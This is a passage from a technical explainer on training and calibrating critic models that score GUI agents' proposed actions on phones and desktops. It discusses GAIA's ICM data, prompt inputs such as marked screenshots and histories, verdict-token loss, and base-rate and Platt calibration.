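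The controlled test by Wu and colleagues seems to point the other way, because the critic with 50,000 rule-made negatives did better than the one with 50,000 negatives chosen by GPT-4o. The results on OS-Critic Bench also show which kinds of step each critic, and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, got right:

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
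| None | 58.27% | 66.23% | 302 of 369 | 128 of 369 |
| Rule-made negatives | 60.03% | 69.37% | 334 of 369 | 109 of 369 |
| GPT-4o's negatives | 55.42% | 67.33% | 339 of 369 | 70 of 369 |

F1 combines the share of correct steps that a critic accepts with the share of accepted steps that are correct. Wu and colleagues report accuracy and F1, and the last two columns can be calculated from those figures because half of the test steps are correct.

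The result doesn't contradict GAIA's argument, because choosing which mistakes to collect is separate from choosing how to label them. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that letting GPT-4o guess which steps are wrong can do harm, whereas Wang and colleagues use the recorded action to label real mistakes. Wang and colleagues' labels have different faults, which this experiment didn't test.

The last column even gives some support to GAIA's side. The critic trained on rule-made negatives did better overall only because it accepted more of the correct steps. It caught fewer wrong steps than the untrained model, and the wrong steps in this test are real mistakes made by an agent. More data of the same kind did not help much. After the same type of training on the full set of about 310,000 examples, the critic caught 125 of the 369 wrong steps, still slightly fewer than the untrained model.

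One possible reason is that people performed the correct actions in this data, while a program generated the wrong ones. A critic could learn to tell them apart by incidental signs, such as a tap at the exact centre of a detected box. A real agent's mistake might not show those signs, so the critic would judge it correct. GAIA's data make this shortcut harder to learn because the same agents produced both the correct and the wrong actions.

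This reading is uncertain for two reasons. The untrained model and the one trained on rule-made negatives differ by only 13 verdicts out of 738, which could easily be chance. Also, when Wu and colleagues continued training on the full dataset with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching the right verdict, the critic caught 186 of the wrong steps. The rule-made examples must therefore have contained useful information that the model didn't learn in the first stage of training.

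A fairer test would train two critics on the same correct steps but different wrong ones. One critic would learn from an agent's real mistakes, labelled by comparison with the recordings, and the other from mistakes generated by rules. The test would then evaluate both on human-labelled steps from several agents. Until someone runs it, it is probably sensible to take most wrong steps from real agents and use rules to generate the kinds that recorded screens can't supply, such as stopping too early or failing to recover.

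### Equal numbers of correct and wrong steps

Wang and colleagues balanced the correct and wrong steps in their data to prevent bias in training. Without balancing, the share of correct steps would vary with the agent and the dataset. On the test data, UI-TARS 1.5 chose the recorded action at 55.8% of steps in AndroidControl but 32.9% in GUI-Odyssey. If the training data had the same proportions, a critic could recognise a GUI-Odyssey screen, answer "wrong" without looking at the proposed action, and be right 67% of the time.

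Wang and colleagues remove this shortcut by balancing each dataset separately, but this means throwing examples away. At a success rate of 32.9%, they would discard about half of the agent's wrong steps to match the number of correct ones.

Having equal numbers of correct and wrong steps overall doesn't guarantee balance within each type of action. App openings make up 13% of the sampled wrong steps. If they made up only 5% of the correct steps, 72% of the app openings in the training data would be wrong, and the critic might learn to distrust app openings in general. A developer can check for this by counting the correct and wrong examples of each action type.

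Training examples don't have to be split evenly between correct and wrong, and other datasets use different proportions. About 48% of the examples in *OS-Oracle* are wrong, compared with 55% in *UI-Genie*. *VisCritic* uses about 1.6 wrong examples for every correct one. Dai and colleagues have far more wrong actions than correct ones, but each of their training pairs contains one of each, so the verifier trains on both kinds equally often. The balance still affects how a developer should interpret the critic's scores, because an agent in real use may be right far more or far less than half the time.

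### GAIA's second round

Once Wang and colleagues had a working critic, they used it to find more examples:

1. They ran the agents on the training data again. At each step the agent proposed several actions, and ICM chose among them.
2. They compared the chosen action with the recorded one and labelled it correct or wrong, using the same matching rules as before.
3. They kept roughly equal numbers of each, which gave 41,200 correct steps and 40,300 wrong ones. Nearly two-thirds of these came from GUI-Odyssey.
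4. They added the new steps to the original data, for a total of about 352,000, and trained ICM-r2 on the combined set. Like ICM, it is built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

The new wrong steps are useful because the first critic misjudged many of them. In the first round, a negative is any wrong step an agent took, which may be easy for the critic to detect. In the second round, ICM has already scored the action and could have rejected it. If it scored a tap on "Wallpaper" highest of eight candidates when the recorded tap was on "Display", it has a weakness that more training might correct.

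A wrong step changes the critic more during training if the critic gives it a high score. With cross-entropy, the loss on a wrong step with score $s$ is $-\log(1-s)$. A wrong tap scored at 0.05 has a loss of about 0.05 and hardly changes the model, while one scored at 0.95 has a loss of 3.0, nearly sixty times as much. A second critic that starts from the original Qwen model won't give these exact scores at first, but the same steps are likely to remain difficult after it has learned the easy ones.

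Not all the new negatives are wrong actions that ICM accepted. If ICM rejects all eight candidates, the system falls back on the first, so it can take a wrong action that ICM had correctly rejected. The second round also reused datasets ICM had already trained on, where it probably made fewer errors than it would on new screens. New recordings might therefore have exposed more of its weaknesses.

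A more serious problem is that this procedure also collects labelling errors. Suppose that of 100 steps labelled wrong, 90 are wrong and 10 are valid actions that the demonstrator didn't take. A good critic might give high scores to 18 of the mistakes and 7 of the valid actions. If a developer keeps only the steps that the critic scored highly, the share with faulty labels rises from 10% to 28%. For example, if ICM picks the Back button that the demonstrator didn't use, the second round adds that step to the training data as a mistake.

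Xiao and colleagues look for difficult negatives more directly. They train a first critic and add the wrong actions it accepted to the data. They then continue exploring on simulated phones, retraining both the agent and the critic after each round. Over three rounds, the critic's score on their single-step test rose from 68.2% to 79.6%, with the largest improvement in the first. Wang and colleagues stopped after one extra round, and ICM-r2 guided most agents slightly better than ICM had. Before running another round, it would be worth having people check a few hundred of the steps labelled wrong that the critic scored highest, since these are the most likely to be correct.

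## What the critic needs to see: screen, instruction, history and proposed action

Each training example pairs a label with a description of the step, and the critic can only learn distinctions that appear in the description. If the history is missing, for instance, the first tap on a button looks the same as the fifth useless repeat. For ICM, Wang and colleagues use four inputs: the screenshot, the goal, the history and the proposed action.

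### An example prompt

ICM's released data lists these inputs in a fixed order, with a label before each one. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the format because it ran ICM-r2 alongside its own method. That method also picks among an agent's candidate actions, but its judge is Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. *Bel* prompts Jev without training it.

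This is how a prompt in GAIA's format might look for the mistaken tap on "Notifications":

```
You check the actions of an agent that operates an Android phone.
Decide whether its current action is a correct next step towards
the goal. The screenshot shows the phone before the action. If the
action is a tap, a hollow red circle marks where it would land.
Possible actions: Tap at [x, y], Swipe to (direction), Type (text),
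Open (app), Home, Back, Enter, Wait.
Answer with one word: correct or wrong.
```

The goal of the task (instruction): Turn on dark mode.
Action (plan) history: 1. Open Settings
Current action of the agent: Tap at [540, 1500]
Screenshot: (the settings list, with a red circle on "Notifications")
```

The correct answer here is "wrong". The input labels, action names and red circle follow GAIA's format, while the opening instructions are an illustration. The released format also includes a "Complete" action, which Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't list. ICM may therefore have trained on some steps in which an agent declared a task finished, although the published matching rules don't cover such steps.

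Wu and colleagues arrange their prompt similarly. It explains the critic's role and the output format, lists the permitted actions, then gives the task. The list helps because whether an action is sensible can depend on the alternatives. Swiping through the home screens to find Settings is reasonable for an agent that can only tap and swipe, but wasteful for one that can open an app by name.

A trained critic's input must also be in the same format as its training data. Fan and colleagues, for example, had to convert AndroidControl's scroll directions to the finger directions used in ICM's data before running ICM-r2.

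The wording of the question can also affect accuracy. Fan and colleagues asked Jev about the same steps in several ways, using part of a test set that Wanyan and colleagues had released. Jev was right on 73.5% of steps when asked "Is the agent's decision for this step correct or incorrect?" with a short definition of each answer (a correct decision, for example, "should be executed"). It was right on only 59.9% when a plainer yes-or-no question, "Is this decision correct?", came after the instruction and the proposed action. Fan and colleagues counted any probability above 0.5 as a "yes", so a different cut-off might have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning should make a critic less sensitive to wording, because the critic learns from the labels what the question means. A developer who only prompts a model should first try several wordings on labelled steps.

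### The instruction

ICM receives only the overall goal, as it would in real use, so judging the tap requires knowing that dark mode is usually a display setting. If the prompt also contained a step instruction, ICM would only need to check whether the tap hits the right row.

The disadvantage is that the agent may know more than the critic. On AndroidControl, Wang and colleagues tested ICM with agents that had step instructions and agents that did not:

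| Agent | Goal only: alone | Goal only: with ICM | With step instructions: alone | With step instructions: with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 58.2% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 60.6% | 63.4% | 81.8% | 81.2% |

ICM helped both agents less when they had step instructions, and slightly lowered the step success of Qwen2.5-VL. This is partly because the agents made fewer mistakes for ICM to correct. But ICM can also reject a good action because it doesn't see the step instruction. For example, if the demonstrator used the search box and the step instruction tells the agent to do the same, ICM may still choose "Display".

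One possible remedy is to show the critic the agent's own plan for the step. This is riskier than showing it a person's instruction, because the plan itself may be wrong. If an agent decides to look for dark mode under "Notifications", a critic that assumes the plan is right will approve tapping "Notifications". The prompt should therefore still include the overall goal, and the critic should judge both the plan and the action.

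### The screen

A critic can receive the screen as an image or, like V-Droid's verifier, as a text list of its elements. The list gives the exact name of each labelled element. It can also include whether a switch is on, which a screenshot may show only by the position of a small circle. Because the proposed action refers to an element in the list, the verifier doesn't have to identify what is at a pair of coordinates.

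A text description of the screen leaves out anything the app doesn't describe, such as an unlabelled icon, a photograph or the colour of a warning. A screenshot shows all of these, and a critic can use one on any device without access to the app's internal structure. Lee and colleagues believe this is why their critic works on websites, phones and desktops.

A model working from a screenshot has to work out where each button begins and ends, and it can miss small visual differences. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent that had to draw a red circle in Windows Paint chose "dark red", and their critic approved the choice. A text description that named the colour might have exposed the mistake.

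Resolution is another problem, because many systems shrink large images to save computation. ICM's scripts divide each screenshot into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and allow at most 3,600 patches. The phone screenshot in the example needs about 3,350, so it fits at full size. A desktop screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels needs over 10,000, so the system shrinks it to a little under 60% of its width and height, and small text may become illegible. The click checker in *GUI-Actor* avoids this by reading a full-resolution crop of up to 1000 by 1000 pixels around the click. The crop is enough to check whether a click hits the intended button, but it can leave out a better option elsewhere on the screen.

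Fan and colleagues removed the screenshot to measure how much Jev depends on the screen. On one part of the test set, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.6%, below the 63.6% scored by a simple rule that uses only the type of action. On another part, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 70.8%.

These results don't show whether screenshots or text work better, because nothing replaced the missing screenshot. A direct comparison would require training one critic on screenshots and another on text descriptions of the same screens, which is feasible because AndroidControl contains both. Until someone runs that experiment, a screenshot is probably the safer default for a critic that has to work with many apps, and developers can add the text description where it is reliable.

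### Drawing the tap on the screenshot

To identify what "Tap at [540, 1500]" will touch, the critic has to locate that point in the screenshot and then read what is there. If a circle already marks the point, the critic only has to identify the item under it, such as "Notifications".

Fan and colleagues tested how much it helps to mark the proposed tap on the critic's screenshot. At each step, their agent, GUI-R1-3B, proposed its usual action and eight random alternatives, and the critic, Jev, scored them. Across six test sets of phone, website and desktop steps, the agent's step success was 60.7% on its own and 65.4% with Jev's help. In the 65.4% setup, Jev received a separate copy of the screenshot for each proposed tap, with a translucent red circle where the tap would land. When Jev had only the text of the action, just a small part of the 4.7-point gain remained. When it had the screenshot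 and the coordinates but no circle, the gain was larger but still significantly below 4.7 points.

The style of the mark made little difference. On the five test sets that Fan and colleagues had not used to tune the method, GUI-R1-3B alone averaged 63.9%:

| Mark on the screenshot | Step success |
|---|---|
| Translucent red circle | 68.5% |
| Half the size | 68.4% |
| Double the size | 68.3% |
| Outline only | 68.8% |
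| Green instead of red | 68.6% |

The standard circle has a radius of about 2.5% of the screen's longer side, or 60 pixels on the example phone. It fits inside a settings row 200 pixels tall, and the label stays visible through it.

Since Fan and colleagues didn't train Jev, their experiment doesn't show whether a trained critic could learn to interpret coordinates without a mark. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that marks still help after training. They trained one version of their critic on screenshots with a red X at the proposed point and another on screenshots without the X, then used each to guide the agent Qwen3-VL-32B. Without the X, task success fell from 25.3% to 20.8% on WebArenaLitev2 (154 website tasks) and from 51.5% to 46.4% on AndroidLab (138 phone tasks).

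Each of these drops amounts to seven tasks, and Lee and colleagues ran each version only once. When they ran the full system three times, the standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points on both sets, though it was as high as 2.0 for some other methods. The marks therefore probably help, but how much is uncertain. They are also easy to draw, so there is little reason to leave them out.

The coordinates in the text have to match the image that the critic receives. Jev's images are at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side, so a tap at (540, 1500) on the example phone becomes (353, 980). Some models instead use a grid from 0 to 1000, on which the same tap is (500, 625). If the developer forgets to convert the coordinates, the text and the mark will point to different places.

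Actions without a position, such as going back, need no mark. Lee and colleagues instruct the critic to ignore any red X in the image when judging such an action, because the X may be left over from an earlier step. They mark swipes, which have a start and an end, with a blue arrow.

### The agent's description of its own action

Many agents write a short description before each action, such as "Tap Display to find dark mode". This can help a critic, because a swipe down the settings list makes more sense if the agent has said it is looking for an option further down. But the description may not match the action. The agent could write "Tap Display" and then give the coordinates of "Notifications".

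Lee and colleagues found such a case when they tested GUI-Critic-R1, the critic that Wanyan and colleagues trained. An agent's output described a click on the "Sales" menu, which was the right choice, but its coordinates pointed to the "Catalog" icon next to it. GUI-Critic-R1 approved the click. Lee and colleagues' critic, which received a screenshot with a mark on it, detected that the click would land on "Catalog".

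During training, a critic may learn to rely on the description of the proposed action and largely ignore the screenshot. In many examples the description alone is enough to predict the label, because an action is usually correct if the plan behind it is good and wrong if the plan is poor. Reading the description is also easier than locating a point on a crowded screen. A critic that relies on the description will miss errors in which the plan is right but the tap is wrong.

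To discourage this, Lee and colleagues hid the agent's description in 30% of the training examples, so that the critic had to judge those from the action and the marked screenshot. They also tried other proportions:

| Descriptions hidden in training | WebArenaLitev2 | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.3% | 47.1% |
| 30% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| 50% | 26.0% | 49.3% |

Hiding 30% of the descriptions made no difference on the website tasks and added six successes on the 138 phone tasks. Hiding half did slightly better than hiding 30% on websites and worse on phones. Lee and colleagues suggest that too much hiding makes training unlike real use, where the critic always receives the description. They may be right, but the two settings differ by only one to three tasks, which is weak evidence about the best proportion.

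A simpler solution is never to show the critic the description of the current action. GAIA's format gives ICM only the action, and Fan and colleagues do the same with Jev. The critic can't be misled by a description it doesn't see, but it also can't use the description to understand an ambiguous swipe or to notice that a tap doesn't match what the agent said it would do. Leaving out the description seems better for a critic that answers with a single word. The description is more useful to a critic that writes feedback, which can tell the agent that the tap missed its intended target.

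### The history

The history can help a critic recognise repetition. A second tap on "Display" may be sensible if the first one didn't register, but a fifth probably means the agent is stuck. The history also contains facts that are no longer on the screen, such as whether the agent has already copied an address it needs to paste.

For a single verdict, the history seems to matter less than the screenshot. When Fan and colleagues removed the history from Jev's prompt, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.0%, while removing the screenshot lowered it to 57.6%. The history may matter more in live use, where agents get stuck in loops. In recordings, the earlier actions come from a demonstrator who was mostly doing the right thing, so a critic trained on GAIA's data has seen few histories full of failed attempts, which is where a critic would be most useful.

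#### A list of past actions

The simplest history is a list of the actions so far. It takes little space, even on GUI-Odyssey's longer tasks, and it can't be wrong about which commands the agent issued. But raw commands can be hard to interpret. "Tap at [540, 1210]" means little without the screenshot from that step. In live tests, Fan and colleagues gave Jev the type of each earlier action and any typed text, but not the position of earlier taps. This history could show that the agent had tapped three times, but not whether it had tapped the same button each time.

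"Tapped Display" is much clearer, but if the name comes from the agent's own description, the history may record a tap on "Display" when the agent hit "Notifications". Looking up the element under each tap in the accessibility tree would be safer where the tree is reliable.

Neither kind of list shows what happened after an action, so the critic has to infer from the current screenshot whether the earlier steps succeeded.

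#### A running summary

Lee and colleagues use a summary of the agent's progress that records results as well as actions. After each step, their critic model compares the previous screenshot with the current one and updates this short summary. For the dark mode task, the summary might record that the agent has opened the display settings but that its last tap changed nothing. It can also combine several small steps into one line, such as "Successfully logged in".

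They tested the summary and the checks on proposed actions separately on WebArenaLitev2:

| Checks on actions | Running summary | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Yes | No | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| No | Yes | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 25.3% | 45.5% |

The summary alone helped both agents more than the checks alone. The summary goes to the agent before it chooses an action, so this result is not evidence that a summary improves a critic's verdicts. In the third row, nothing judges the proposed action, and the agents do better when they have a good account of what they have already done. When the checks are on, the call that judges the action receives an ordinary list of earlier steps.

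Adding the checks to the summary raised success by another 1.9 points for Qwen3-VL (three tasks) and 2.6 for Gemini (four tasks). The checks raised success much more on their own, so the two methods seem to prevent some of the same failures. But they are not interchangeable, since with Qwen3-VL the summary alone fixed nine tasks that the checks alone did not, and the checks fixed seven that the summary did not.

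Writing the summary doesn't seem to require special training. Lee and colleagues replaced their trained summariser with the original Qwen3-VL-8B model and kept a separately trained critic for the checks. The agent completed 24.7% of tasks, one task fewer than with the full system. Adding only the summary, which takes an extra model call, raised the agent's average step time from 8.2 to 11.5 seconds.

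A summary can also introduce errors that a list of actions can't. In one phone task, an agent tried to delete an alarm but only closed its detailed view. The summary recorded the alarm as deleted. Since each new summary starts from the previous one, an error like this can persist for the rest of the task. A critic that received the summary might then approve the agent's decision to stop. If the critic is given a summary, it would be sensible to include the list of actions too and tell the critic that the current screenshot takes priority.

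### The next screen

A critic that waits until after the action can see what the action did. *VisCritic* describes one that runs the screenshots from before and after the action through the same image network and looks for what changed. It then judges whether the action succeeded, whether the task has progressed and what kind of error occurred, if any. Mobile-Agent-v3, a system for operating phones, also compares the two screens. Seeing the result makes some mistakes easy to detect. If the page that opens is titled "Notifications", the critic no longer needs to work out where the tap landed.

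A critic that needs to see the screen after an action judges too late to prevent the action, and is also harder to train on GAIA's data. The data include the next screen for each correct action, but not for the agent's wrong taps, because nobody executed them. To get the missing screenshots, a developer would have to carry out those taps on a simulated phone.

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, the critic used before execution agreed with people 88.7% of the time, and the critic used after execution agreed with them 90.6% of the time. The critics answered different questions, so this small gap doesn't measure the value of the extra screenshot.

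A critic can instead try to predict the next screen. Lee and colleagues trained a critic to describe what it expects to happen before it gives a verdict. A larger model wrote the explanations it was trained on, and was told the outcome of each action. For correct actions, this was a description of the real change, taken from the recorded next screenshot. For flawed actions, it was a predefined outcome, such as that tapping an empty area changes nothing. When the critic was trained on explanations in which the larger model had to guess the outcomes, the agent's success rate on WebArenaLitev2 fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. Recorded next screens can therefore improve a critic's training even if the critic never receives them when it is used.

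Other researchers try to produce the predicted screen itself. *Code2World* (2026), for example, presents a model that writes code that can be rendered as a screen. A critic could then compare the present screen with the predicted one before the agent acts. This takes more computation, and Lee and colleagues warn that accurate predictions are difficult for complex interfaces. The prediction may also be wrong about actions that can't be undone. If the model predicts that a "Delete" button will open a confirmation box, but the app deletes the file immediately, the critic will approve the tap.

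## Training on a single verdict token

The prompt contains the goal, the history, the proposed action and the marked screenshot, and the critic completes it with a single verdict token. A developer trains the critic like any other language model, by raising the probability of the right next token. For the mistaken tap on "Notifications", that token is "wrong".

### From predicting text to predicting a verdict

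In ordinary training, the loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and the logarithm is natural. Each term is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

If a developer applied this loss to a critic's whole prompt, the model would also learn to predict "Turn on dark mode" and the coordinates of the tap. A critic never has to write these, and they would crowd out the verdict, which would be one term among a hundred or more. Developers therefore mask the prompt, which means removing its terms from the sum. The model still reads the masked tokens, but training doesn't try to improve its predictions of them. If the critic answers with the verdict alone, the remaining loss is

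$$L = -\log P_\theta(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $y$ is the label, "correct" or "wrong". (Training software often leaves one more token unmasked, a marker that ends the reply. It is the same in every example, so the model soon predicts it almost perfectly.)

To get the probability of $y$, the model first gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a number called a logit, $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

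$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the critic gives "correct" a logit of 2.0 and "wrong" a logit of 0.5 for the "Notifications" prompt, while the other tokens have negligible probability. The score is then $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}) = 7.39/9.04 = 0.82$, so the critic is fairly confident that a bad tap is correct.

The gradient shows how the loss changes as each logit rises. For a softmax with cross-entropy it has a simple form, the probability of the token minus 1 if that token is the label, or minus 0 if it isn't:

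| Label | Loss | Gradient for "correct" | Gradient for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 0.20 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| "wrong" | 1.70 | +0.82 | −0.82 |

Training moves the logits in the opposite direction to the gradient. Because the label here is "wrong", the logit for "correct" falls and the logit for "wrong" rises. Subtracting the whole gradient from the two logits would lower the score from 0.82 to 0.47. If the label were "correct", the same step would raise the score only to 0.87, because the critic was already close to the right answer. In practice, one example changes the score much less, since training adjusts weights that also affect the critic's answers on every other screen.

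### GAIA's formula and the usual token loss

Wang and colleagues print a slightly different loss for ICM. If $j$ is 1 for a step labelled "correct" and 0 for one labelled "wrong", their loss on one step is

$$L = -\left[\,j\log P(\text{correct}) + (1-j)\log\bigl(1-P(\text{correct})\bigr)\right]$$

For a correct step, this loss is the same as the usual one. For a wrong step, it uses $1-P(\text{correct})$, the combined probability of every other token in the vocabulary, whereas the usual loss uses only the probability of "wrong". Xiao and colleagues write the loss for UI-Genie's critic in the usual way. The two losses are equal for a wrong step only if all the probability falls on "correct" and "wrong".

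Early in training, some of it will. A general model might want to begin its reply with "The" or "This". Suppose that on a bad step it gives "correct" a probability of 0.3, "wrong" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.6:

| Loss on a step labelled "wrong" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA's printed formula | $-\log(1-0.3)$ | 0.36 |
| Usual token loss | $-\log 0.1$ | 2.30 |
| Softmax over the two verdict tokens only | $-\log(0.1/0.4)$ | 1.39 |

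The gradients differ even more. The usual loss pushes the logit for "wrong" up by 0.9 and pushes the other tokens down. GAIA's formula pushes "wrong" up by only 0.04, and the other tokens up by a combined 0.26. The model can therefore lower GAIA's loss by starting its answer with "The", without learning to output "wrong". The score could also mislead a developer who compares only the two verdict tokens, because this bad step gets $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ even though the printed loss is low.

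Wang and colleagues probably trained ICM with the usual loss, since they describe the loss as standard cross-entropy on the output tokens and used ms-swift, a general framework for fine-tuning language models. The difference between the formulas also fades once the model has learned to answer with one of the two words. Under the usual loss, it learns this quickly from both correct and wrong steps. A developer writing the training code from scratch should still use $P(\text{wrong})$ for wrong steps, or restrict the softmax to the two verdict tokens, which makes the formulas identical.

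### Why the score approaches a probability

A critic never sees exactly the same step twice in use, so it has to treat similar steps alike. Suppose that a share $q$ of the steps that look a certain way to the critic have the label "correct", and that it gives all of them the score $s$. Its average loss on them is

$$\bar L(s) = -q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/s = (1-q)/(1-s)$, which is true only when $s=q$. The loss curves upwards on both sides, so this is the minimum. If 70% of these steps have the label "correct", the average loss is 0.61 at a score of 0.70, 0.69 at an undecided 0.50, and 1.39 at an overconfident 0.99.

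A loss is called a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the best expected result. Cross-entropy and the squared difference between score and label are both proper scoring rules. The absolute difference is not. With that loss, the critic would do best by giving all these steps a score of 1, because most of them are correct.

The result depends on the labels, how the model fits them and which steps are in the data. Because $q$ is the share of steps *labelled* correct, the critic also learns the matching rule's mistakes.

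Chen and colleagues measured how much label quality matters by training three versions of their critic. They had experts check 100 labels from each source, tested the critics on held-out steps and used each one to guide the same agent on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks:

| Who labelled the steps | Labels right | Critic's accuracy | Agent's task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
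| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Without a critic, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks. Critic accuracy closely follows label quality. With the best critic, the agent completed only about three more tasks than with the worst. This difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence on its own.

Overfitting is a problem even when every label is right. The derivation assumes that the critic gives similar steps similar scores, but a model with 7 billion parameters can memorise individual examples. If 70 of 100 similar steps are labelled correct, the model can lower its training loss below 0.61 by memorising which 70 and scoring them near 1 and the rest near 0. It will then give a new step of the same kind an extreme score, although 0.70 would be right. Accuracy may barely drop, so a developer should also track the loss on held-out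 steps and stop training when it starts to rise. Holding out whole tasks or apps is better than holding out single steps, because two screens from the same task can look almost identical.

### Correcting for the base rate

GAIA's training data is balanced, so ICM's scores need adjusting to an agent's base rate $b$, the share of its proposed steps that are correct. A score that was accurate on the balanced data will be too low for an agent that is usually right and too high for one that is usually wrong.

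The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let $x$ stand for everything the critic sees about a step. In balanced data, the odds that the step is correct depend only on how much more often $x$ occurs among correct steps than among wrong ones:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{correct})}{P(x\mid\text{wrong})}$$

In use, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by $b$ to $1-b$, so the odds have to be multiplied by that ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. With $s'$ as the corrected score,

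$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s}+\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the odds become $1.5\times 9 = 13.5$ to 1, and the corrected score is 0.93. If the agent is right 30% of the time, the odds fall to 0.64 to 1, and the corrected score is 0.39.

These are realistic differences. Wang and colleagues report step success for several agents without a critic, and those figures can serve as base rates:

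| Agent and test | Base rate | What a score of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B on AndroidControl, with step instructions | 81.8% | 0.87 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 on AndroidControl, goal only | 55.8% | 0.65 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 on GUI-Odyssey | 32.9% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o on GUI-Odyssey | 11.4% | 0.16 |

The correction shifts all of an agent's scores by the same amount in log-odds, so it doesn't change which of eight candidates scores highest. It matters when the developer needs to know the probability that a step is correct, for example to decide whether the agent should ask the user before sending a payment. With a base rate of 90%, a raw score of 0.50 corresponds to a 90% chance that the step is correct, so rejecting every step below 0.50 would discard many correct ones.

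If the training data isn't balanced, the developer also has to correct for the imbalance by subtracting $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$ from the log-odds, where $\pi$ is the share of training steps labelled correct. About 45% of UI-Genie's examples are correct, so the developer would add 0.20 to the log-odds before applying the base rate.

All of this assumes that only the proportions change, so that correct steps in use resemble the correct steps in training, and likewise for wrong steps. This is reasonable if the developer balanced the data by discarding examples at random and then uses the critic with the same agent on similar tasks. It is doubtful for GPT-4o, because ICM's training data came from UI-TARS agents, which behave differently. On GUI-Odyssey, GPT-4o's clicks hit the target 11.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for UI-TARS 1.5, so misplaced clicks make up more of its mistakes. If ICM is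 unusually good or bad at spotting misplaced clicks, the 0.16 figure will be wrong.

The base rate of correct actions also has to come from the same kind of actions the critic scores. An agent's randomly sampled candidates may be wrong more often than its usual first choice, so a base rate measured on first choices can be too high for sampled candidates.

### Calibration on held-out steps

A critic is calibrated if, among the steps it scores at 0.80, about 80% are correct, and likewise at every other score. Instead of deriving a correction from the base rate, a developer can measure the errors on labelled steps that were not in the training data and fit a correction to them. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

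$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \alpha\log\frac{s}{1-s}+\beta$$

The base-rate correction is the special case with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\log(b/(1-b))$. A value of $\alpha$ below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which helps when the critic has overfitted. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The developer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by minimising the same cross-entropy on the held-out steps, with the critic's weights fixed.

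Calibration takes few labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) calibrated a model that judges whether solutions to maths problems are correct, and found that about 100 labels were enough for the best results. For a phone critic, people could label 300 steps in two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. Human labels are worth the effort because calibrating against a matching rule makes the score a good estimate of whether the action matches the recording, rather than whether it is correct.

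Agnihotri and Kapoor used their judge to train another model, then checked the judge's calibration on that model's solutions. They sorted the solutions into ten bins by score and compared the average score in each bin with the share of solutions that were correct. The average gap, known as expected calibration error, was 0.074. A second judge used the same language model and was also calibrated with Platt scaling, but its score came directly from the probabilities of the answer tokens, and its error was 0.141. Platt scaling therefore can't repair every fault in a score, although a critic fine-tuned on verdicts might do better than the second judge, which had no such training.

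A low calibration error can also be misleading. If 60% of an agent's steps are correct, a critic that gives every step a score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore compare judges with proper scoring rules, which measure both calibration and how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Calibration doesn't automatically carry over to harder tasks. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the other model mostly failed, their judge gave its solutions an average score of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that models that score the steps of maths solutions also overestimated the chance of success before calibration, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. Calibration removed most of this bias. The base-rate formula predicts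 such an overestimate, since a weaker model is right less often. A developer who switches to a new agent, or moves an existing one to longer tasks, should therefore label some new steps and refit the correction.

The GAIA paper reports ICM's accuracy but not its calibration. Some indirect evidence suggests that raw scores from different critics aren't comparable. Fan and colleagues let a critic replace an agent's first choice only when that choice scored below a threshold, which they selected on labelled steps to maximise step success. For the agent GUI-R1-3B, the best threshold was 0.80 with Jev as the critic, 0.60 with ICM-r2 and 0.10 with GUI-Critic-R1. Thresholds selected this way don't measure calibration, but a developer who copied a threshold from one critic to another could get poor results.

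### Choosing the verdict words and reading the score

The method is simplest if each verdict is a single token. Chen and colleagues chose "True" and "False" partly because each is one token for Qwen2.5-VL, the model family their critic is built on. A word such as "incorrect" may be split into two tokens, perhaps "in" and "correct", and the score then has to come from the first token or combine both. "correct", "Correct" and "correct" with a space in front can also be three different tokens, so a developer who trains on one and reads the probability of another will get meaningless scores.

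Xiao and colleagues instead added two new tokens to the vocabulary, one for positive and one for negative. These can't be split or confused with ordinary text. But the model has to learn their meaning from scratch, so using a word like "correct", whose meaning it has already roughly learned, may help when there are few examples.

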